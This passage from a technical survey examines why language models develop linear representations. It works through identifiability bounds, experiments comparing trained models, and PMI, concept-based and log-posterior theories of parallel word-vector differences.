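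where $\mathrm{sd}_x$ is the standard deviation across texts and $y$ runs over all tokens except $y_0$ and at most one other. A second term, $t_2$, is the same with the roles of texts and tokens exchanged. Two more terms, $t_3$ and $t_4$, are the largest differences between the two models' standard deviations, by token and by text. The log-likelihood variance distance is then

$$d_{\mathrm{LLV}} = \max\{t_1,\; t_2,\; \lambda t_3,\; \lambda t_4\}$$

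The weight $\lambda$ can be any positive number. The researchers set it to $10^{-5}$ in their experiments because $t_3$ and $t_4$ serve only to make the distance a proper metric. Since $t_1$ takes a maximum over tokens without weighting them by probability, a rare token counts as much as a common one.

To compare representations, they take the vector $L^\top f(x)$ from the proof of linear identifiability, which lists the log-odds of $d$ tokens against $y_0$. They standardise each coordinate, find the pairs of directions along which the two models' vectors vary together most strongly, and subtract the average covariance from 1. The result, $d_{\mathrm{SVD}}$, is 0 for models with the same predictions. Their theorem is

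$$d_{\mathrm{LLV}}(p,p')\le\epsilon \;\implies\; d_{\mathrm{SVD}}\big(L^\top f(x),\,\tilde L^\top\tilde f(x)\big)\le 2d\,\epsilon$$

and the same bound holds for the unembeddings. The factor of 2 arises because each log-odds is a difference of two log-probabilities, and each of these contributes a discrepancy with a standard deviation of at most $\epsilon$. Combining $d$ coordinates contributes the factor $d$.

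The bound requires strong assumptions. The models must have the same vocabulary and the same dimension. Every choice of $d$ tokens from the permitted set must give an invertible matrix $L$, whereas ordinary diversity requires only one such choice, and a similar condition applies to texts. The log-odds must vary, and certain covariance matrices must be invertible. Even when these assumptions hold, the bound is uninformative unless $\epsilon$ is below $1/(2d)$, because $d_{\mathrm{SVD}}$ can never exceed 1. This threshold is 0.25 in two dimensions, but about 0.00012 in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1.

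A follow-up by an overlapping team, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, uses a simpler distance. Let $u(x)$ be the list of a model's scores for all tokens, or logits, shifted so that they average zero. The logit distance is the root mean squared difference between the two lists:

$$d_{\mathrm{logit}}^2 = \mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert u(x)-\tilde u(x)\rVert^2$$

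They prove that the embeddings of two models with the same dimension are close to linearly related when this distance is small compared with the spread of the logits in their least variable direction. They also work out how far a small KL divergence can help. If every token has a probability of at least $\tau$ after every text, with $\tau < 1/3$, then

$$2\,d_{\mathrm{KL}}\;\le\; d_{\mathrm{logit}}^2 \;\le\; \frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\,d_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

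The right-hand bound is nearly useless for language models. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and the least likely token has a probability of one in ten billion. The factor in front of $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is then about $2\times10^{13}$. At a divergence of 0.001, the bound would allow the two models' logits to differ by about 650 for a typical token, although no two logits of such a model can be more than 23 apart. The dependence on $\tau$ can't be improved by more than logarithmic factors.

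When two models have close but not identical log-odds, the "none" claim is more robust than the "all" claim. If the rows of log-odds for two word pairs are clearly not proportional in one model, a small enough change to every entry can't make them proportional, whereas almost any change destroys exact proportionality. A parallel pair in one model therefore implies at most nearly proportional log-odds in the other. Even under diversity, as the previous section showed, a stretched coordinate can hide an approximate parallel.

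### Tests on trained models

When Roeder and colleagues published their theorem, they also tested whether separately trained models are linearly related. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear maps that make two sets of vectors correlate most strongly. The mean correlation is 1 if one set is a linear transformation of the other and 0 if they are unrelated. Their cleanest test used an artificial task with 18 classes, in which a neural network labelled the data. They then trained new networks of the same design, so a perfect fit was possible in principle. The mean correlation between two of these new networks levelled off at its maximum after about 4,000 training steps.

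They then tested networks trained to match patches from the top and bottom halves of small photographs. The correlation rose with more training, more data and more hidden units (from 64 to 8,192). Finally, they ran about 2,000 sentences through four sizes of GPT-2 and compared the models at the last layer and three earlier ones, after reducing each layer to between 16 and 768 principal components. The last layers were much more alike than the earlier ones, as the theorem would suggest, although it doesn't cover models of different widths like these. Reducing the layers to principal components also discards the directions that vary least, which could conceal disagreements about rare tokens.

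Nielsen and colleagues showed how the agreement can fail. They trained an image classifier with two-dimensional embeddings ten times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The classes formed clusters around the origin. "Automobile" and "truck" were neighbours in all ten runs, as were "cat" and "dog", but other neighbours differed between runs. In one run the trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another between automobiles and horses. These two models had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55.

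The pair resembles the exchange of "woman" and "queen" above, but it is weaker evidence than the theorem. The KL divergence between the two models was about 1.1, so their predictions were far from equal. Two dimensions also force ten classes into a ring in which each has only two neighbours, whereas a language model with thousands of dimensions has much more room. The researchers had to construct model pairs by hand to get a tiny divergence with dissimilar vectors. In these pairs, increasing the length of the unembeddings from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean correlation stayed at or below 0.001 and $d_{\mathrm{LLV}}$ stayed near 1.32.

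In another experiment, they assigned points in a plane to 4, 6, 10 or 18 classes by angle and trained networks of five widths, from 16 to 256 units per layer, with 20 random starts each. They kept only models with accuracy above 90 percent. Wider networks had closer distributions and more similar representations. The theoretical bound held throughout, but many pairs had distributions too far apart for it to limit how much their representations could differ. Width doesn't appear in the bound, so the trend comes from how wide networks learn.

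Distillation, in which a student model learns to copy a teacher's predictions, comes closer to the situation in the theorems. Nielsen and colleagues (2026) trained students on images by minimising either the KL divergence or a version of the logit distance. Students trained on the KL divergence could match the teacher's predictions and still lose concepts that a linear probe could read from the teacher. Training on the logit distance preserved these concepts better. The "all" claim therefore fails in these trained networks, though they are image classifiers and not language models.

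Gorbett and Jana (2026) ran the most direct recent test on language models in *Ventriloquist LLMs*. They used 4,000 examples to fit an affine map from one model's final-layer vectors to another's, then generated text by passing the mapped vectors through the second model's output layer. They tried 34 pairs of models, ranging from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Some pairs produced fluent text without further training, but many did not. Text quality correlated at 0.90 with the share of tokens that the two models' tokenizers split identically, and it was poor whenever the first model had fewer than 4 billion parameters.

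On 100 multiple-choice questions with four options, Qwen2.5-7B scored 70 percent and Llama3-8B scored 58 percent. Qwen's vectors scored 68 percent when mapped into Llama's output layer, while Llama's scored 48 percent when mapped into Qwen's. If the two models made the same predictions and satisfied the diversity condition, the map would be invertible and lose no information in either direction. One would expect this asymmetry if the stronger model's vectors contain most of the information in the weaker model's, plus some that the weaker model lacks.

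The identifiability theorem guarantees a linear relation between two models' representations only when the models have equal distributions and dimensions. Gorbett and Jana write instead that the architectures, objectives and data must match. But the architectures can differ, and training two identical networks on the same data does not guarantee equal distributions.

### Where real text breaks the assumptions

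Training on the same text doesn't guarantee that two models share a distribution, because a softmax can't reach the distribution of the text if any continuation is impossible. A softmax uses exponentials, which are never zero. Impossible continuations arise because many tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, split a rare character such as an emoji into several pieces, and no valid text continues with "queen" after the first piece. The true log-odds are then infinite. Training keeps pushing the probability of "queen" down, and one model may stop at $10^{-8}$ and another at $10^{-12}$, with almost no difference in loss but a difference of about 9 in log-odds. The theorem still holds for any two models that do match, but fitting the same text is not a reason to expect these log-odds to match, which weakens the "all" and "none" claims equally.

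A model's dimension may also be too small to match the distribution of real text exactly. Marconato and colleagues cite a proof that softmax models with real-valued inputs can approximate any conditional distribution if the dimension is large enough, but say only that similar results "may apply" to next-token predictors. If the matrix of log-odds for real text has more linearly independent rows than a model has dimensions, the model can only approximate it, and two training runs may produce different approximations.

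This can create linear structure as well as destroy it. In a one-dimensional model, all nonzero differences are parallel regardless of the text. Linear structure in a narrow model is therefore poor evidence that a wide one has it, which weakens the "all" claim. Its absence in a wide model is also poor evidence that a narrow one lacks it, which weakens the "none" claim. It is safer to infer presence in a narrow model from presence in a wide one, or absence in a wide model from absence in a narrow one. A least-squares fit to a table of log-odds in fewer dimensions keeps proportional rows proportional, unless it reduces them to zero. Language models don't train by least squares, though, so this is only a rough guide.

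Training can also end at different optima. The theorem covers this case if the optima have the same distribution. But models can have equal losses and different distributions, as models A and B illustrate, and then neither claim follows.

The theorem does not apply to two models with different vocabularies, because their distributions are over different sets of tokens, so it supports neither claim for such a pair. If we compare only the tokens that both models have and rescale their probabilities to sum to one, the probabilities still fit the softmax formula, but the two models can use the same token differently. If one vocabulary contains "luckiest" and the other spells it "luck" and "iest", the second model must give "luck" extra probability wherever "luckiest" would fit. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) conjectures that linear maps relate the representations of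 different models, but motivates this with models that share a tokenizer and have similar training data.

### Below the final layer

The theorems do not apply to the middle layers, where most reported linear features lie. In those layers, both claims can fail even when two models make identical predictions. We can apply an invertible but curved function to the vectors of a middle layer in any network and have the next layer begin by undoing it. The predictions stay the same, but differences that were parallel before are generally not parallel afterwards, so the "all" claim fails. Removing the function from the altered network makes them parallel again, so the "none" claim fails too.

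A transformer of fixed design can't undo every such function, so its middle layers may have less freedom than this argument suggests. Nielsen and colleagues describe identifiability for intermediate layers as an open problem. Evidence from trained models suggests that the middle layers do differ more between models than the last layers. Gorbett and Jana found that linear alignment failed almost entirely in the early and middle layers and appeared only in the last one or two. They conclude that the models they studied share output geometry but not internal reasoning. Chen and colleagues' transfers between the hidden layers of two Gemma 2 models are a partial exception.

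## Which properties of the data make linear structure appear?

An explanation of parallel differences based on the data must identify which properties of text would make log-odds proportional. The proposals with the weakest assumptions concern only how often two words occur near each other, which can be checked by counting. Others make the stronger assumption that whole texts are generated from hidden concepts, which can't be observed directly.

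### Word vectors as compressed counts

Programs such as word2vec learn only from which words appear near which. The natural measure of that is pointwise mutual information (PMI). If $P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ share a short window of text, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their overall frequencies, then

$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j) = \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

A PMI of 0 means that two words occur together as often as they would by chance, and 0.69 means twice as often. Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014) that word2vec in effect learns vectors whose dot products reproduce a table of PMI values, up to a constant. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), start from a more exact 2025 result for models of this type. In that result, each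 coordinate of the learned vectors, taken across all words, is an eigenvector of a table $M$ that is close to the PMI table, scaled by the square root of the size of its eigenvalue. A model with $d$ dimensions keeps the eigenvectors with the $d$ largest eigenvalues.

Every symmetric table has eigenvectors, so this requires nothing special of language and doesn't produce parallel differences by itself. But it does turn the question of whether differences are parallel into a question about counts. With enough dimensions, the king–queen and man–woman differences are parallel exactly when the "king" row of $M$ minus the "queen" row is a multiple of the "man" row minus the "woman" row.

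PMI is also closely related to the log-odds of a language model. For a context that consists of a single word $c$,

$$\mathrm{PMI}(\text{king},c)-\mathrm{PMI}(\text{queen},c) = \log\frac{p(\text{king}\mid c)}{p(\text{queen}\mid c)} - \log\frac{p(\text{king})}{p(\text{queen})}$$

PMI subtracts out the effect of overall word frequency, which next-token prediction depends on. Suppose that "king" is four times as common as "queen", that "man" and "woman" are equally common, and that some context word doubles the odds of the male word in both pairs. The PMI difference after that word is then 0.69 for both pairs. The log-odds are 2.08 for "king" over "queen" and 0.69 for "man" over "woman". After a neutral word they are 1.39 and 0, so the log-odds of the two pairs are not proportional across contexts. A regularity in PMI can therefore give exact parallels in word vectors but only approximate ones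 in a next-token predictor.

### Hidden vectors and paraphrases

Arora, Li and colleagues proposed a model of how such text is generated in *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings* (2016). In their model, a hidden vector drifts slowly over a sphere as the text goes on, and a word is more likely when its own vector has a larger dot product with the hidden one. With some further assumptions, the PMI of two words is roughly proportional to the dot product of their vectors, which explains why a few hundred dimensions can reproduce a huge table. But Arora and colleagues assume that words have vectors and that their log-probabilities depend linearly on the hidden vector. The drift also doesn't make the king–queen difference parallel to the man–woman difference. That requires the further assumption that the two pairs have matching probability ratios. Jiang and colleagues note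 that later explanations by Ethayarajh and colleagues and by Ri and colleagues also assume matching ratios.

Carl Allen and Timothy Hospedales tried to get the ratios from meaning, in *Analogies Explained* (2019). Their basic notion is the paraphrase: "king" paraphrases the pair "man" and "royal" if the words found near "king" have the same distribution as the words found near "man" and "royal" together. For any context word $c$, the definition of PMI then gives

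$$\mathrm{PMI}(\text{king},c) = \mathrm{PMI}(\text{man},c)+\mathrm{PMI}(\text{royal},c) + \log\frac{p(\text{man},\text{royal}\mid c)}{p(\text{man}\mid c)\,p(\text{royal}\mid c)} - \log\frac{p(\text{man},\text{royal})}{p(\text{man})\,p(\text{royal})}$$

The last two terms vanish if "man" and "royal" occur independently of each other, both in general and near $c$. If "queen" paraphrases "woman" and "royal" in the same way, subtracting one equation from the other cancels "royal" and leaves the man–woman difference. This derivation assumes that "king" decomposes into "man" and "royal". The vector arithmetic then follows because the logarithm turns a product of probabilities into a sum.

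Jiang and colleagues find a uniformity assumption in this line of work somewhat unrealistic, but the equation above doesn't depend on it. The independence assumption is the more serious problem, since words that describe the same person tend to occur together.

### Attributes that act independently

Korchinski and colleagues replaced paraphrases with attributes in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025). They treat each word as a bundle of two-valued attributes, such as male or female and royal or common, each of which affects how often two words meet. A small symmetric example shows the mechanism. Suppose that two words of the same gender meet 1.5 times as often as chance and two of different gender 0.5 times as often, that the factors for rank are 1.8 and 0.2, and that the factors multiply:

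| | king | queen | man | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| queen | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| man | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| woman | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

Dividing the "king" row by the "queen" row gives $3, \tfrac13, 3, \tfrac13$, and so does dividing the "man" row by the "woman" row. The logarithms of these ratios are the differences between the corresponding rows of the PMI table, so the two gender differences have the same direction and length.

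In general, let $a_{ik}$ be $+1$ or $-1$ according to the value of attribute $k$ for word $i$, and let the factor for that attribute be $1+s_k$ when two words agree and $1-s_k$ when they don't. Then

$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j) = \text{constant} + \sum_k b_k\, a_{ik}a_{jk}, \qquad b_k = \tfrac12\log\frac{1+s_k}{1-s_k}$$

For positive $s_k$, the sum is the dot product of two vectors whose coordinates are $\sqrt{b_k}\,a_{ik}$ and $\sqrt{b_k}\,a_{jk}$. Each attribute has its own coordinate, so changing a word's gender moves its vector by $2\sqrt{b_k}$ along the gender coordinate, whatever the word's rank.

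The attributes produce this only because agreeing in gender has the same effect on royals as on commoners, which in the table means that $2.7\times 0.1 = 0.9\times 0.3$. Real text surely violates this equation in places, because a king and a queen are often married and so appear in the same sentence more often than it predicts. The analogies seem to work anyway. Karkada and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Chiang and colleagues, who deleted every sentence containing both words of a pair such as "king" and "queen" and found that the analogies still worked. Korchinski and colleagues attribute this to the low rank of the PMI table: a few strong patterns, each spread across many words, determine the vectors, so altering a handful of entries hardly changes them.

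This theory comes closest of the word-vector theories to deriving parallel differences from a fact about text. It still assumes that words come in complete sets of combinations, with a "queen" for every "king", but many words have no such counterpart.

### Symmetry and the circle of months

Karkada and colleagues extend the approach from two-valued concepts to times and places. They assume that how often two words for times or places appear together, relative to chance, depends only on the distance between those times or places. "March" and "April" would then be related exactly as "September" and "October" are. They call this translation symmetry and find that it describes the counts for months and historical years well, with an association that fades roughly exponentially with distance.

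To see what follows, take the simplest symmetric table for the months, in which the entry for months $i$ and $j$ is the cosine of their angular separation on a clock face with twelve hours. With $\theta_i = 2\pi i/12$,

$$\cos(\theta_i-\theta_j) = \cos\theta_i\cos\theta_j + \sin\theta_i\sin\theta_j$$

The right side is the dot product of the points $(\cos\theta_i,\sin\theta_i)$ and $(\cos\theta_j,\sin\theta_j)$, so the table's vectors lie on a circle, 30 degrees apart and in calendar order. Any other table with this symmetry is a sum of such cosines with different frequencies. Each frequency adds a circle, and the months go around the $n$th circle $n$ times. If the association fades exponentially over a distance $\sigma$, measured in half-years, the squared radius of the $n$th circle is roughly proportional to $1/(1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2)$. The circle that the months go around once is therefore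 the largest, and a plot of the two leading principal components shows a single ring.

On that ring, the step from January to February is at right angles to the step from April to May. "One month later" is therefore a rotation by 30 degrees rather than a fixed direction, and one matrix still turns every month into the next. The circle of weekdays in language models would arise in the same way. The shape of a concept's representation depends on how the concept's values are related in text, and symmetry alone does not favour straight lines.

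Some linearity survives even so. Karkada and colleagues prove that a linear probe can recover a word's position along the scale from surprisingly few components. A position that runs from $-1$ to $1$ around a loop is a sum of sine waves,

$$x = \frac{2}{\pi}\Big(\sin \pi x - \tfrac12\sin 2\pi x + \tfrac13 \sin 3\pi x - \dots\Big)$$

and each sine is a coordinate of the vectors, up to scale. On a finely divided loop, a probe that reads only the slowest circle accounts for 61 percent of the variance in position, one that reads five circles for 89 percent, and one that reads ten for 94 percent. Years don't wrap round, and their leading component rises across most of the range, which should make them easier to decode. In word vectors trained on Wikipedia, the probe's error for years fell at the predicted rate as the researchers added components.

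In the most informative experiment, Karkada and colleagues deleted all the co-occurrences of one month with another from a table of 25,000 words and computed 1,000-dimensional vectors from the rest. The months, apart from the ambiguous "May", still formed a ring in the right order, so the information must have come from other words. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August". A few strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

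Karkada and colleagues explain this with a hidden time of year $t$. Suppose that word $i$ has a favourite season $t_i$ and appears at time $t$ with probability $P(i)\,(1+g(t-t_i))$, where $g$ is a symmetric bump that averages zero over the year, and that two words are independent once $t$ is given. Multiplying two such probabilities and averaging over the year removes the terms with a single $g$ and leaves

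$$P(i,j) = P(i)P(j)\big[1+\tilde K(t_i-t_j)\big]$$

where $\tilde K$ depends only on how far apart the two seasons are. The symmetry is now a consequence of the hidden variable instead of an assumption. With $N$ seasonal words, the leading eigenvalues grow in proportion to $N$, while deleting the months' entries alters only $12^2 = 144$ cells, so for large $N$ the leading eigenvectors barely move. A related argument concerns truth: *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* cites work by Ravfogel and colleagues in which a linear representation of truth arises because true statements tend to occur alongside other true statements.

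All these proofs are about word vectors. Karkada and colleagues compared the predicted shapes with the internal vectors of large language models and found good agreement for months, years and the 48 contiguous US states. Word-pair counts can't fully account for that agreement. The equation for word vectors fixes lengths and angles, but a softmax model can make the same predictions with different ones, so the months could form a thin ellipse instead of a ring, and a probe for position would still work. Pair counts also don't capture the effect of context. When a prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the arrangement of the months becomes more circular from layer to layer.

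### Concepts behind whole texts

A language model predicts the next token from the whole text before it, and Jiang and colleagues make their assumptions about such texts. They assume $m$ hidden concepts, each with the value 0 or 1. Every combination $c$ of values corresponds to its own token, so the token reveals all the concepts. A text fixes some concepts, which they call its core concepts, and leaves the rest open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty and leaves gender open, so the next token is "king" or "queen" with the probabilities of male and female among royals. In general, the probability of a token after a text is the probability of its combination $c$ given only the values of the text's core concepts.

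The one-to-one map from combinations to tokens is a strong idealisation. It excludes synonyms and words with two meanings, and it needs $2^m$ tokens for $m$ binary concepts. A vocabulary of 50,000 can therefore cover only 15 concepts, and the 27 that Park and colleagues tested would need about 134 million tokens. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that not every combination has a natural token, but report that linear structure persisted in simulations that omitted some combinations.

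For a concept $i$, let $\Delta_c = g(c_{i\to 0}) - g(c_{i\to 1})$ be the difference between the unembeddings of two tokens that differ only in that concept and share the rest of $c$. Write $d$ for a context, meaning a list of fixed and open concepts, and let $S_i$ be the span of the embeddings $f(d)$ of all contexts that leave concept $i$ open. Theorem 3 of Jiang and colleagues assumes that the model's log-odds satisfy

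$$\log\frac{\hat p(c_{i\to 0}\mid d)}{\hat p(c_{i\to 1}\mid d)} = \log\frac{p(C_i=0)}{p(C_i=1)}$$

for every $c$ and every context $d$ that leaves concept $i$ open. The conclusion is that the projections of all the $\Delta_c$ onto $S_i$ are parallel.

The published proof expands the vectors in an orthonormal basis, but a few lines are enough. By the log-odds formula, the left side is $f(d)\cdot\Delta_c$. The right side is a number that depends only on the concept, so call it $\alpha_i$. For two combinations $c$ and $c'$, subtracting one equation from the other gives

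$$f(d)\cdot(\Delta_c-\Delta_{c'}) = \alpha_i-\alpha_i = 0$$

This holds for every context that leaves concept $i$ open, so $\Delta_c-\Delta_{c'}$ is orthogonal to $S_i$. The projections of $\Delta_c$ and $\Delta_{c'}$ onto $S_i$ are therefore equal, which is stronger than being parallel.

Independent concepts appear to satisfy the premise. Suppose gender is independent of everything else and 60 percent of people in the text are male. Then the probabilities of "king" and "queen" are in the ratio 60 to 40 after any text where the next word refers to a monarch of unstated gender. The ratio is the same for "man" and "woman" when the next word refers to a commoner, because the probabilities of the other concepts cancel. Independence is implausible in real text, though, because most rulers in history books are men and most nurses in older novels are women.

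### What the projection leaves

Even if two concepts are independent, that supports the theorem's premise only for contexts compatible with both pairs of tokens. For king–queen and man–woman, these are the contexts that leave both royalty and gender open. But the premise also covers contexts that rule out a pair. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" leaves gender open, but in this model it rules out both "man" and "woman", so both have a true probability of zero. Fitting the data perfectly does not determine the log-odds a softmax model gives to two impossible words. The proof still works on the smaller span of the compatible contexts' embeddings.

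On that span, however, the result has little to do with gender. Every context in it gives the same log-odds for "king" against "queen", $\alpha_{\text{gender}}$, and the same log-odds for "king" against "man", $\alpha_{\text{royalty}}$. If neither constant is zero, dividing each difference by its constant and subtracting as before shows that the projected gender and royalty differences are parallel *to each other*. This is the trivial parallelism of a model that predicts words from their frequency alone. If men and women are equally common in the text, $\alpha_{\text{gender}}$ is zero and so is the projected gender difference.

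A text that leaves gender open is assumed to carry no information about gender. The difference between "He is the" and "She is the" appears only in contexts that determine gender, which the projection excludes. Jiang and colleagues leave these contexts out because the true log-odds are infinite there, and they use a separate argument about gradient descent to cover them.

They also extend the theorem to dependent concepts. Each concept depends directly on a few neighbours, and the log-odds premise applies only to contexts that fix all of these. They conclude that if concept $i$ has $n$ neighbours, the projected differences lie in a subspace of at most $2^n$ dimensions, and they compare this result with a finding that truthfulness occupies several directions. Their premise implies more, because it gives every pair the same log-odds in a given context, so the subtraction again makes all the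 projections equal. But it again assigns log-odds to pairs that the context makes impossible. If royalty is a neighbour of gender, every context that the premise covers has already ruled out either "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". The data then provide no basis for comparing the step from "king" to "queen" with the step from "man" to "woman".

Theorem 3 derives parallel vectors from equal log-odds, which is nearly the same condition in different notation. The concept model was meant to explain why the log-odds are equal, but it does so only when the text gives no information about the concept.

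### Representations as log-posteriors

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, set out to drop the one-to-one map. Their hidden concepts can have any number of values and depend on one another in any way. They assume only that the text $x$ and the next token $y$ are independent once the concepts $c$ are known:

$$p(x,y)=\sum_c p(x\mid c)\,p(y\mid c)\,p(c)$$

Their theorem relates the embedding to the posterior $p(c\mid x)$, which is the probability of each combination of concept values given the text. It starts from Bayes' rule, which for any combination $c$ gives

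$$\log p(y\mid x) = \log p(c\mid x)+\log p(y\mid c)-\log p(c\mid x,y)$$

The left side does not involve $c$, so one can average the right side over $c$ with any weights. Liu and colleagues use $p(c\mid y)$. They then subtract the equation for a reference token $y_0$, which turns the left side into $f(x)\cdot g_0(y)$, and collect the equations for $d$ tokens with linearly independent $g_0(y)$. Inverting the matrix $L$ of these differences, as in the proof of linear identifiability, gives

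$$f(x) = A\,\big[\log p(c_i\mid x)\big]_i + b - r(x), \qquad A = L^{-\top}D, \qquad D_{ji}=p(c_i\mid y_j)-p(c_i\mid y_0)$$

The bracket lists the log-posteriors of all combinations, $b$ is a constant vector, and $r(x)$ collects the terms with $\log p(c\mid x,y)$. The equation is exact for any model that fits the distribution and has diverse unembeddings. If $r(x)$ were negligible, the embedding would be an affine function of the log-posteriors.

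There is one case in which $r(x)$ is plainly zero. If each of the chosen tokens reveals the concepts completely, then $p(y\mid x)$ is $p(c\mid x)$ for the revealed combination times a constant, and the result follows in one line. But that is the assumption of Jiang and colleagues that Liu and colleagues wanted to avoid. In its place they put three further conditions:

- Near-invertibility: the text and the next token together almost determine the concepts, so that the most likely combination has a probability of $1-\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ close to 0.
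- Slow variation: the distributions $p(c\mid y)$ for the chosen tokens differ from the reference token's by a total variation distance that shrinks faster than $1/|\log\varepsilon|$.
- Coverage: for every $c$, $\log p(c\mid x,y)$ differs between a chosen token and the reference token by at most $\delta$, which also goes to 0.

Suppose reviewers who liked a film write "good" with probability 0.9 and "bad" with probability 0.1, and those who disliked it do the reverse. If the text so far makes a favourable opinion 90, 99 or 99.9 percent likely, the posterior log-odds of that opinion are 2.2, 4.6 and 6.9. The log-odds of "good" against "bad" are 1.5, 2.1 and 2.2, and can never exceed $\log 9$. An embedding that has to reproduce these predictions flattens out as the posterior log-odds keep growing, so the relation between the two is curved.

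Liu and colleagues' claim that $r(x)$ adds nothing when $\varepsilon$ is exactly zero does not hold in this example. A text that settles the opinion makes $\varepsilon$ zero and the log-odds of the opinion infinite, but the log-odds of the words stay at 2.2. The reasoning fails because the average gives weight to combinations that the text has ruled out, whose log-probability is minus infinity.

The slow-variation condition avoids this by making the two words nearly uninformative. If their probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, and a text makes a favourable opinion 99.9 percent likely, the linear term is 0.138 and the remainder is 0.098. Both are small, but the linear term is supposed to approximate the log-odds of the words, which are only 0.040. Shrinking the remainder is not much use if the log-odds shrink too. Liu and colleagues concede that the condition is hard to verify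 rigorously in practice and hope that a more general one can replace it.

An earlier version of *I Predict Therefore I Am* claimed that $A$ is invertible, and the conference abstract still does. But each row of $D$ is the difference between two probability distributions, so its entries sum to zero. $A$ therefore sends any list of identical numbers to zero and can't be invertible. Even without this problem, 27 two-valued concepts would have 134 million combinations and only a few thousand dimensions to represent them, so the map would lose most of the information in the posterior. The later version of the theorem states only that the map is linear.

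### From log-posteriors to directions and probes

Suppose that the affine relation does hold. It concerns combinations of concepts, and a direction for gender requires another step. Let two texts differ only in one two-valued concept $k$, in the sense that the probabilities of all the other concepts, given the value of $k$, are the same after both. Moving from one text to the other then changes $\log p(c_i\mid x)$ by one amount for every combination with $k=1$ and by another for every combination with $k=0$. Because $A$ sends identical numbers to zero, only the difference between the two amounts counts. This difference is the change in the log-odds of the concept, so

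$$f(x_1)-f(x_0) = \big(\text{change in the log-odds of } k\big)\cdot \tilde a_k$$

where $\tilde a_k$ is the sum of the columns of $A$ for combinations with $k=1$. All such pairs of texts have parallel differences, and adding a multiple of $\tilde a_k$ to an embedding has the same effect as changing the evidence about $k$.

A probe needs a stronger premise, that the concepts are independent of one another given the text. The log-posterior of a combination is then a sum over concepts, and the embedding becomes

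$$f(x) = b' + \sum_k \lambda_k(x)\,\tilde a_k, \qquad \lambda_k(x)=\log\frac{p(c^k=1\mid x)}{p(c^k=0\mid x)}$$

with a constant vector $b'$. If the vectors $\tilde a_k$ are linearly independent, there is a weight vector $w_k$ for each concept with $w_k\cdot\tilde a_k=1$ and $w_k\cdot\tilde a_l=0$ for every other concept $l$. Then $w_k\cdot(f(x)-b')=\lambda_k(x)$, which is exactly what a logistic probe computes. For instance, let $\tilde a$ be $(1,0)$ for gender and $(1,1)$ for language, with $b'=0$. A text with log-odds of 2 for gender and $-1$ for language has the embedding $(1,-1)$. The probes $(1,-1)$ and $(0,1)$ recover 2 and $-1$. The gender probe and the gender direction are different vectors, as they were for Park and colleagues.

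Without independence given the text, the probability that $k=1$ is a sum over combinations, and the logarithm of a sum is not a linear function of the logarithms of its terms.

A particular concept is linear because of this independence. Gender and rank describe the four combinations male royal, female royal, male commoner and female commoner, but so do gender and a contrived concept that is 1 for male royals and female commoners and 0 for the other two. The theorem about log-posteriors applies equally to both descriptions, with the same $A$ and the same embeddings, because it refers only to the four combinations. If gender and rank are independent given the text, both have linear probes. The contrived concept does not, since no straight line separates two opposite corners of a rectangle from the other two. If gender and the contrived concept were independent instead, the contrived concept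 would have a linear probe and rank would not. So the softmax and the logarithm explain why concepts that vary independently become directions, but it must be a property of the language itself that rank is such a concept and the contrived one is not.

### Tests of the log-posterior theory

Liu and colleagues simulated data by drawing two-valued concepts from random dependency graphs and scrambling them into binary observations, then trained models to predict a masked observation from the others. A linear classifier recovered the concepts more accurately as the number of observations grew and the number of concepts stayed fixed, which fits the idea that the relation tightens as the observations come closer to determining the concepts. The result also held for graphs with more and fewer connections. But classification accuracy tests the theorem only indirectly, because it requires only that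 the two values of a concept fall on opposite sides of a boundary, which a curved relation like the one for film reviews also allows. The true posteriors are known in a simulation, so regressing the embeddings on the log posteriors would have tested the theorem directly.

For trained models, they used word pairs for the 27 concepts of Park and colleagues. For each concept, they computed a difference vector and trained a linear classifier. They then normalised both sets and multiplied them together. The theory predicts that the product will be close to the identity matrix, because each classifier should respond only to its own concept. They report this pattern in LLaMA-2 and Pythia models, and further results for Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1.

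The near-zero entries off the diagonal are weak evidence, since unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are almost orthogonal. The diagonal entries are informative only if the classifier and the difference vector come from different words, because a classifier trained to separate two groups of points will tend to align with the difference between the groups, whether or not the embeddings are related to log-posteriors.

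Liu and colleagues also looked for the concepts without labels. They trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set, on the final layers of three Pythia models. For each concept, they picked the feature that best tracked the classifier's probability. The average correlation stayed below 0.8 for all four kinds. The autoencoders' training may explain part of this shortfall, because it rewards reconstruction and sparsity, which don't favor one concept per feature when the concepts are strongly dependent.

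## What does training add to what the data supply?

Training can affect a model's linear structure in two ways. It determines which distribution the model learns, because no model of limited size trained for a limited time matches its data exactly. It also selects one of the many sets of vectors that produce that distribution. If training makes the log-odds of two word pairs proportional, then by Lemma 8 every model with the same predictions also has the parallel differences in $\mathcal N$. But other models with the same predictions may lack linear structure that comes only from training's choice of vectors.

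A training method's implicit bias is its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Two such solutions may have the same distribution, or they may differ in something the data don't determine, such as the log-odds between two impossible words.

### A classifier inside next-token prediction

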